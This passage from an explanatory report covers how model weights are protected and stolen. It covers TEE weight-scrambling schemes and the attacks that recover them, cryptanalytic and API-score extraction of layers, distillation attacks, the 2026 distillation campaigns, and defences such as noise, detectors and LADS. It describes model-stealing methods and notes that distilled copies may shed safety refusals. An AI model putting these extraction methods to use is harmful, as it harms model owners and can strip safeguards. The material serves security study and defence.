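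### The September 2026 tests

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned four public models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters: BERT-base, the image model ViT-Base, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The tasks were recognising 100 kinds of object in pictures, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This gave ten combinations of model and task.

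The attacker in these tests owns the device, knows the public base model, and sees every version of the scrambled weights that reaches the GPU. The attacker can also use the deployed model to label a set of inputs up to 1% of the size of the original training set. Zhou and colleagues measured the average accuracy of the surrogate models.

| Scheme | Scrambled weights used directly | Weights after recovery |
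|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four blocks combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |

For comparison, an attacker who ignored the scrambled weights and trained the public base model on the same small set of examples got 62.5%, while one who had the true weights got 91.1%.

Used directly, the scrambled weights did no better than random guessing, which would average about 40% on these tasks, and much worse than the free public model. After recovery, the same weights scored within about one percentage point of the originals. A vendor checking that a stolen copy doesn't work would see only the first result, which makes the protection look excellent.

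Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between schemes mean very little. The 28-point gap between 62.5% and 90.5% is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared with every scheme.

This is because all four blocks leave the directions of the columns largely intact. Shuffling and scaling never mix one column with another. A sparse change leaves nearly every number in a column as it was. A low-rank change alters every number, but only along a few directions. If it has rank 2 and the columns are 768 numbers long, 766 independent directions are unaffected. Combining the blocks adds little protection, because none of them hides what the others leave visible.

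Changing the secret regularly, as LoRO and ArrowCloak do, can even weaken the protection, although it is normally good practice in cryptography. Each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights, and comparing the versions can reveal more than any one of them does.

The largest model tested had only 1.54 billion parameters, which is small even for a phone. All the tasks were classification, so the results don't cover models that write long answers, where small errors in the weights might matter more. The attacker also knew the public base model. A company that trained its own model from scratch and never published it would not be exposed to this attack, although the attack by Saini and colleagues shows that it could be exposed to others.

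Zhou and colleagues propose a new scheme that does mix columns. Each released column blends two original columns, and the rows are blended too, so no released arrow corresponds to a single original one. Under the same attack, the surrogates averaged 62.2% on nine of the ten pairs. An attacker who ignored the scrambled weights would have averaged 62.4% on those nine, so the weights gave no advantage on average. The results varied between pairs. On one pair the surrogate reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the public model alone, and on another it reached only 53.4%, compared with 68.4%.

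This result is promising, but the test was weak because Zhou and colleagues used an attack designed for the old building blocks without adapting it to the new ones. They acknowledge this and make no general claim of security. ArrowCloak also did well in 2025 against the attack it was designed to resist, but was broken about a year later.

In a prototype, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme, about the same as the 923 with ArrowCloak. GPU computation took only 5 or 6 of those milliseconds. The rest was spent scrambling, moving data in and out of the TEE, and correcting the results. The prototype was written in Python and a commercial version would surely be faster, but the small share of time spent on the GPU shows why designers want the two processors to exchange data less often.

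### Mixing all the columns

A vendor could hide the directions more thoroughly by mixing many columns together instead of two. GroupCover, a scheme from 2024, does this within groups of columns, but the TEE must then do far more work to undo the mixing than in the lighter schemes. GroupCover also chooses its groups by similarity, not at random. Zhou and colleagues note that the public base model may therefore help an attacker guess which columns belong together.

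*Amulet*, published in December 2025, mixes all the columns but avoids most of the TEE's work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, surround each weight matrix with two large random matrices, Q1 and Q2. Leaving out some further masks, the GPU calculates

    (x Q1)(Q1⁻¹ W Q2) = (xW) Q2

The matrix Q1 cancels, leaving the output mixed by Q2. The next layer's weights are prepared to cancel Q2, so the output can go straight to that layer without returning to the TEE. The TEE takes part only twice per request, to mask the input and to unmask the final output. ArrowCloak and most of the other schemes need the TEE in every layer.

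Mixing the numbers causes a problem between the multiplications, where a network typically applies a simple function to each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. Applying it to mixed numbers gives the wrong result. For example, 5 and −3 should become 5 and 0, but their sum and difference, 2 and 8, include no negative number to replace. Amulet therefore briefly exchanges the mixture for a shuffle, hidden inside a larger matrix, because a shuffle doesn't interfere with such a function. It then restores the mixture. All of these steps run on the GPU.

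On a laptop, the protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones. They ran 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely in the TEE, and about twice as fast as models protected by the best earlier scrambling scheme. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, and the slowdown didn't grow with the size of the model. The protected models also needed more storage. One small image model went from 43 to 56 MB, while a larger one in the same family tripled, from 223 to 677 MB. The protected models gave the same classifications as the originals in every test.

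Mao and colleagues also claim much stronger security than the other schemes. They give a proof that the scrambled weights and intermediate results contain no information about the true weights, so the customer learns only what they can infer from the model's answers. The proof treats each layer separately, then uses a general theorem about combining secure steps. To support it, they compared the statistics of the weights before and after scrambling, which is a much easier test to pass than a determined attack.

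The September study didn't include Amulet, so its 62.2%, measured against a single attack, can't be compared directly with Amulet's mathematical proof, which other researchers still need to check. After ArrowCloak, a vendor would be wise to wait for that check. Before proposing its own scheme, *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) says that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

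### Weights tied to a key or a device

A vendor can also make the weights depend on a key, as logic locking does with a circuit. Zhou and colleagues, who developed NNSplitter, describe two early examples. In a 2020 scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues, the owner trains the network with a secret key, and the network works well only on a chip that contains the key. In a 2019 scheme by Fan and colleagues, the network has layers that need a digital "passport", and a forged passport greatly reduces the network's accuracy.

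Both have practical drawbacks. The first needs modified hardware. Fan and colleagues designed the second mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model, and it works only on models that already carry a watermark. Neither can simply be added to a finished model, so neither suits a company that has already spent millions of dollars on training.

As with KeyObf, the paying customer is a weak point. Li and colleagues, who developed TransLinkGuard, point out that once a customer has the key, anyone can copy the model and the key together.

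A TEE keeps the key away from the customer. In Amulet, for example, the customer's TEE first sends the vendor's server a signed report proving that it is a genuine TEE running the expected software, a step called remote attestation. If the report is valid, the server sends the TEE a key for the encrypted model. The TEE decrypts the model internally and scrambles it before passing it to the GPU. Someone who copies all the visible files to a second device can't use them, because that device's TEE doesn't have the secret.

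Weights locked to a device work only on devices the vendor has approved, and the customer would normally have to ask the vendor for any changes. They therefore lack the portability and easy fine-tuning that make ordinary weights attractive to customers. In these respects they are more like an encrypted core than a plain netlist.

A TEE can also restrict a device to approved models. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which the owner adds a hidden signature to the pattern of activity inside the model, and the TEE checks for it while the model runs. The method worked on models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. It does not stop people from running an approved model elsewhere.

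### Running the whole model in protected hardware

The scrambling is necessary only because the GPU is outside the TEE. Some newer GPUs have their own protected mode, so a vendor can use confidential computing, which keeps the model encrypted in storage and in transit and decrypts it only inside the protected processors. The GPU then works with the true weights at nearly full speed, and the customer has no scrambled matrices to analyse.

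The slowdown is now quite small on suitable hardware, compared with a factor of 50 or 112 in an older TEE. *From Models to Services* (November 2026), an overview of security for AI services, reports an overhead of less than 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU, so it approaches zero for larger models and longer texts, where calculation takes up more of the time.

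The main obstacle is the lack of suitable hardware. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely confined to Nvidia's recent server GPUs. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own data centre can buy these GPUs, but the owner of a phone or laptop can't.

Researchers are trying to bring something similar to phones. *ASGARD* (2025) extends a phone's protected area to include the chip's built-in AI accelerator, and reports almost no loss of speed on existing Arm-based chips. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone to protect language models and describes a memory problem. Keeping the model in protected memory lets it answer quickly but prevents other apps from using that memory, while removing it means the phone has to load it again for each request. Both are research systems, and a developer would need the cooperation of phone makers to use either widely.

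A company might also have some protected GPUs but not enough of them. MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released in July 2026, lets one protected GPU share the work with unprotected ones while hiding the weights. *Maverick* (2026) tested it on a model with 72 billion parameters. The scrambled weights took up about 290 GB, roughly twice the usual size, so MOSAIC needed three unprotected GPUs alongside the protected one. The unprotected GPUs took 479 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about two tokens a second. Maverick itself generated text 10 to 12 times faster with a single unprotected GPU, probably in large part because it doesn't try to hide the weights.

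Confidential computing also has known weaknesses, including side channels and transient-execution attacks. Side channels are traces that a calculation leaves outside the protected area, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Transient-execution attacks exploit the way fast processors start on instructions before it is certain they are needed. Zhou and colleagues cite HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that obtained weights from networks inside TEEs through traces in the encrypted data. Manufacturers and researchers have developed countermeasures, but these usually address only particular leaks.

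The studies of scrambled weights mostly leave out such attacks. Saini and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all assume that the TEE works perfectly, and still recover the weights. Protection in practice can be no stronger than these results suggest, and it may be weaker.

The vendor also has to trust the companies that make the processors, since remote attestation depends on keys those companies control. A customer who owns the hardware can study it in private for as long as they like. Once a leak is discovered, the vendor can stop sending models to the affected devices, but it can't take back weights that someone has already extracted. If every customer receives the same model, one successful extraction is enough to expose it.

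## Copying a model through its answers

If an owner keeps the whole model in protected hardware or on its own servers, customers have only black-box access. They can still attempt model extraction, either by working out the weights from inputs and outputs or by distillation, which means training a different model on the outputs until it behaves like the original. Researchers have recovered weights only from small networks and from small parts of large ones. Distillation produces a less exact copy, but it works on the largest models on sale.

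### Recovering the weights of small networks

Someone who can ask for f at any x can rebuild the earlier two-unit network f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, −x + 2), apart from the order and scaling of its units. The graph of f has two bends, which no reordering or rescaling of the units can remove, and the change in slope at each bend gives the size of one unit's contribution. The slope of −3 on the far left shows that only the unit contributing 3 is active there.

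*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to 1994, when Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network with S-shaped units determine its architecture and weights, except for changes that don't affect the outputs. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and others recovered a digit-recognising network with 100,000 weights, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. Later researchers found that the method stopped working in practice after the third layer, partly because a bend from a late layer is easy to mistake for one from an early layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several such problems and recovered nearly all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. On 73% of inputs, the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals'.

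These networks are still tiny, with roughly 7,000 to 25,000 weights. The attacker also had unusually good access. They knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received complete outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. In September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* showed that the attacker can also work out the architecture of networks of this type.

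Transformers are harder to copy because they mix attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong report recovering one complete block with up to 1.05 million weights. Their largest tests took between a quarter and a half of a query per weight, which is possible because each answer is a list of 256 numbers. The recovered block's outputs were within 1% of the original's, even when the original used 16-bit arithmetic. The method recovers the query and key matrices only as a product, so the cancelling matrix M described earlier would not have hindered it.

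Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, each with about 200 million weights. In these tests the attacker fed lists of numbers directly into a block and read lists of numbers from it, whereas a chat service accepts text and usually returns only text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which studies a simpler setting, states that its results have no immediate implications. The whole approach probably has none for now either, at least for anyone who runs a large model as a service.

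### One layer of a commercial model for under $20

In March 2024 researchers recovered some weights from commercial language models. They targeted the last layer, which turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, and this difference can be detected in the model's answers.

Suppose a model has three tokens and an internal list of one number, h. If its last layer is (2, −1, 3), the scores are h times those numbers. One prompt might give (4, −2, 6) and another (−6, 3, −9), but every answer is a multiple of (2, −1, 3). After a couple of answers, an observer knows that the internal list has one number and knows the last layer except for its scale. With a longer list, the answers vary in more directions, up to the number of entries in the list. Counting the directions gives the list's length,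 called the model's width.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The services returned scores for only a few tokens at a time, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used both features to reconstruct the full lists of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
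|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. They also withheld the widths of the two newer models at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, soon published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

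The attack obtained a small part of each model. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the last layer has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it. Even the last layer came out mixed with an unknown matrix G, because the following two versions give identical scores:

    W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g)

W is the last layer and g is the internal list. The attacker can't tell which version the owner stores, and doesn't need to. The researchers acknowledge that the stolen layer had no immediate practical use. The extraction mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a deployed transformer.

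OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that refusing requests that both adjust scores and return them makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They also suggest misleading an attacker about the model's width by adding false directions to the last layer and feeding them random noise. In a demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768. This change to the stored weights does interfere with extraction, but only because the noise slightly changes the outputs.

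Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return scores for the 20 most likely tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026).

Removing most of the uncertainty about G requires a further regularity. Most models normalise the internal list to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible lists form a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. The shape of the ellipse reveals how the layer stretches and rotates its input. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipse of a model 64 numbers wide. But the computation needed to fit an ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model 4,096 numbers wide would need about 69 billion times as much. Given this difficulty, nobody knows how to fake scores that lie on a large model's ellipse, so they propose that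 a trusted party who knows the ellipse could check which model produced an answer.

### Language models as low-rank tables

An attacker may be able to reproduce a model's scores without recovering any of its weights. Imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible continuation, in which each entry is the score the model gives that continuation after that prompt. The table has low rank if every row is a combination of a few basic rows. Here is a fragment of a table of rank 2:

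| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt C | 2 | 3 | ? |

The first two columns show that row C is twice row A plus three times row B. The missing score must therefore be 2·2 + 3·1 = 7, which the attacker can calculate without querying the model.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker who can choose queries can efficiently learn any language model whose probabilities form a low-rank table. Real language models fit this description better if the table holds scores instead of probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that these tables of scores have approximately low rank for a wide range of modern models. It also shows that a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical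 prompts can be combined to generate a response to another prompt.

The same team's *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves that this regularity makes models learnable. It gives an algorithm that produces a new model whose distribution of texts is close to the original's. The running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The algorithm has to choose its queries, because even a model of rank 2 can contain a problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve from random samples of its output.

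The proof doesn't yet cover real models because it requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall very quickly as d grows, like 1 divided by a high power of d. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, the measured error fell only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as large. The algorithm also needs the score of every token, which commercial services don't directly provide. A simplified version learned a rank-4,000 approximation of an 8-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The approximation wrote mostly readable English, with lapses such as "soundly looked down the newspaper".

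### How distillation works

Distillation needs much less from the service, since ordinary text is enough. The attacker submits prompts, keeps the answers, and trains a student model to make each of the teacher's answers more probable. If an answer consists of the tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on, training reduces this quantity:

    loss = −log p(w1 | prompt) − log p(w2 | prompt, w1) − log p(w3 | prompt, w1, w2) − ...

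Here p is the probability that the student gives to a token, given the text before it. The formula depends on the teacher only through the tokens it wrote. If the owner transforms the teacher's weights in any way that leaves its answers the same, such as shuffling, rescaling, compiling or encrypting them, the attacker collects the same training data and ends up with the same student.

Scores help the attacker when the service returns them. A student model can learn more from a photograph labelled "70% fox, 25% dog, 5% cat" than from one labelled "fox", because the scores contain information about how the three animals resemble each other. But distillation from text alone can still improve a student a lot. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, trained small models on answers from Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B went from 43.6% to 73.4%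 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DeepSeek-Math 7B went from 23.7% to 73.2%. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B went from 56.7% to 72.0%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the expected form of an answer, because the students had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. What they object to is competitors doing it.

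### Six attacks compared

Published claims about distillation are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models, questions and number of queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested six methods under the same conditions in October (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, 2026). The teacher was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each method had 1,000 queries and had access only to text.

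| Method | What the student learns from | Average accuracy | Similarity to teacher's answers | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| SODA | Preferring the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answers, without the surrounding text | 61.1% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | Answers to a growing set of follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
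| LoRD | Comparing its own attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| GAD | A second network that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56.3% |

The accuracy is an average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. SeqKD, the simplest method, did as well as any of the more elaborate ones. Model Leeching shows that a student could also do well on the tests without sounding like the teacher.

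The 61% doesn't show how much the students copied, because Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for the teacher or for the student before training. Llama 3.1 8B was already a capable assistant, and the results for different numbers of queries suggest that most of the 61% was there from the start. SeqKD reached 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, while Model Leeching fell from 61.7% to 56.3%. More training also did some damage. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's similarity score dropped to 0.139 and nearly half of its four-word sequences were repeats.

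How closely a student model can imitate the original therefore depends heavily on what the student could already do and on how narrow the task is. In the September 2026 tests of scrambled weights, a public base model trained on a small set of the deployed model's answers was far less accurate than a copy of the true weights. A competitor who could make millions of queries would presumably get much closer.

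A student also learns only the behavior that the questions elicit, so it may not learn the teacher's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons, for example.

### The campaigns of 2026

That warning appeared in February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, more than a thousand times the largest number of queries in the benchmark, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

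| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek was interested in grading, which makes a model's answers useful for more than imitation. The grades a model gives can supply the reward signal for training another model by trial and error. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, help from other firms.

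In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It states that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

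Evidence that distillation happened does not show that it explains the Chinese companies' progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic is a little more careful, attributing their advances "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. Settling the question would require measuring how well the accused companies' models would have done without the data, and neither document includes that measurement.

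The available figures support different conclusions. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even several billion distilled tokens would be a tiny share of the total. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, use far less data, and good examples matter much more there. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look few for the core of a strategy, but that count covers only the campaign Anthropic detected on its own service.

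DeepSeek's researchers had already told the referees of a 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by AI. The agencies dispute this kind of account. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

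Some of the dates in the agencies' evidence also don't fit. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but V3 and R1 had come out by January of that year. The newer models could have contributed to later updates but not to the releases that surprised the industry. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. These problems don't make the accusations false, but they do make the claim about how much distillation contributed much weaker than the claim that large-scale distillation took place.

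### Returning less information

Since rewriting the weights doesn't help, a provider has to change what it sends to customers or whom it serves. Withholding scores is the simplest measure. It blocks or complicates recovery of the last layer, and it makes distillation less efficient without preventing it.

Limiting access to scores also hurts honest customers. Some adjust the scores to force a model's output into a required format. Finlayson and colleagues note that customers can also use scores to check whether a provider has quietly replaced or updated a model. They found that any obvious fix would either require a very different architecture or make the service considerably less useful.

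A provider can instead keep returning scores but add random noise to those sent to suspicious accounts. The right amount is hard to choose, because noise that barely affects one model's accuracy may ruin another's. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's top score usually lies above the second and sets the noise in proportion to that gap. Across more than thirty combinations of model and test, this method brought accuracy to a chosen level with an average error of 0.6 to 1.4%.

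A customer whom the provider flags by mistake loses considerable accuracy. At a setting of 80%, Llama 3.1 8B would fall from 67.1% to about 54% on a test of general knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that this is still better than closing the account, so the provider can act on weaker suspicions. An attacker could average the noise away by repeating a question, but M repetitions reduce the noise's variance only by a factor of M. If the provider always adds the same noise to the same question, exact repetition doesn't help. Their proof covers how hard it is to recover the true scores for a single input, but doesn't limit what a student can learn by training on many different noisy inputs.

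### Monitoring queries and altering answers

Services that return only text need other defences. Liu and colleagues tested ten, using a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. Three of them check incoming questions for signs of distillation in batches of 50.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
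|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |

QEDKS generates its questions from templates, and two of the detectors recognised them every time. SeqKD takes its questions from a pool made up mostly of real users' prompts, so they looked like ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rates mean very little because they were measured on only four ordinary batches. Even a detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest traffic would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on four batches. The false-alarm rate matters to a large provider because, with a million honest customers, a rate of 5% would affect 50,000 of them.

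Unlike these detectors, Anthropic can look at accounts, payments and timing as well as the text of the questions. It has built systems to spot coordinated activity and has tightened checks on the types of account most open to abuse, including those for education, security research and start-ups. Honest applicants for these accounts presumably face more checks too. The company has published no detection or false-alarm rates.

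Three other defences in the benchmark alter the answers to make them worse training material. In eight of nine combinations of defence and attack, they changed the student's accuracy by about a percentage point or less. The exception was the ADS defence against the QEDKS attack, which lowered the student's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%. Two of the nine students did slightly better with the altered answers. These results give little support to the recommendation by the NSA, CISA and FBI to subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing it.

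The remaining four defences try to show afterwards that somebody distilled a model. Three hide a statistical mark in the answers and look for it in the student. One of these, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers, and almost exactly the same value for one trained on unmarked answers. An owner who relied on the test could easily have accused the wrong company. Translating the marked answers into French and back before training, to remove the mark, lowered the student's accuracy by between 5 and 11 points.

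The tenth defence, DuFFin, compares how two models answer a set of test questions. It ranked distilled students above other models in only 2 of 12 comparisons, which is worse than chance. The model it rated most similar to the teacher was another of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had not been distilled in the experiment.

Diao and colleagues designed their defence, LADS, to leave individual customers entirely unaffected. A language model normally chooses among likely tokens at random. LADS controls the random numbers so that different accounts asking similar questions tend to receive the same ones, and therefore similar answers. Each account by itself still gets fresh random numbers every time, so its answers follow exactly the same distribution as before. A distiller with many accounts collects near-duplicates instead of new examples. For K accounts that each make T queries, the expected gap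 between a student's performance in training and on new material shrinks roughly as follows:

    independent answers:          1 / √(K·T)
    simplest version of LADS:     1 / √T

With 50 accounts, the gap is about seven times as large under LADS. In the experiments with Qwen3.5, LADS removed 19 to 44% of what the students gained from distillation. DeepSeek-Math 7B still rose from 23.7% to 60.1% on the school mathematics problems, compared with a rise to 73.2% without the defence. The method works less well when a distiller's questions cover many subjects, because fewer of them are similar. It also reduces the variety of answers for honest groups that use many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations. Diao and colleagues suggest giving these groups separate access.

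Researchers have so far tested LADS only in the laboratory, which is typical of defences. *From Models to Services*, which covers 120 studies of AI services, found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

### Contracts and the law

Providers' clearest legal protection is their contract with the customer. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers whatever rights the company has in the output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models. Anthropic says the three campaigns violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

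A contract binds only the people who accept it, so someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website and trains a model on them has made no promise to Anthropic. A company that persuades customers to hand over answers could be liable for inducing them to break their contracts, as Clear Logic was in a case about chips. Copyright law can also override contract claims over copied text. In 2024 a federal district court in California held that it overrode most of X's claims against a company that had copied and sold public posts.

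U.S. copyright law probably gives a provider little protection against distillation. A distiller doesn't copy the weights file, and the answers may not be protected, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Even if they were, a provider that had given its rights in the answers to the customer would have trouble suing over them.

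Trade secret law is more promising but uncertain. The provider sells answers to anyone, so a single answer is hardly a secret, and studying a product is normally lawful. But the method of collection can matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court held that taking a large part of an insurance database through automated requests could be improper even though any member of the public could have made each request. A provider could similarly argue that millions of answers obtained through fraudulent accounts reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. It would have to persuade the court that a model's general abilities count as a secret, as the contents of a database can.

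Winning such a case against a company in China would also be of limited use if the company had no assets or business that an American court could reach. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions, none of which is a lawsuit: better detection, altered answers and the sharing of information between companies.
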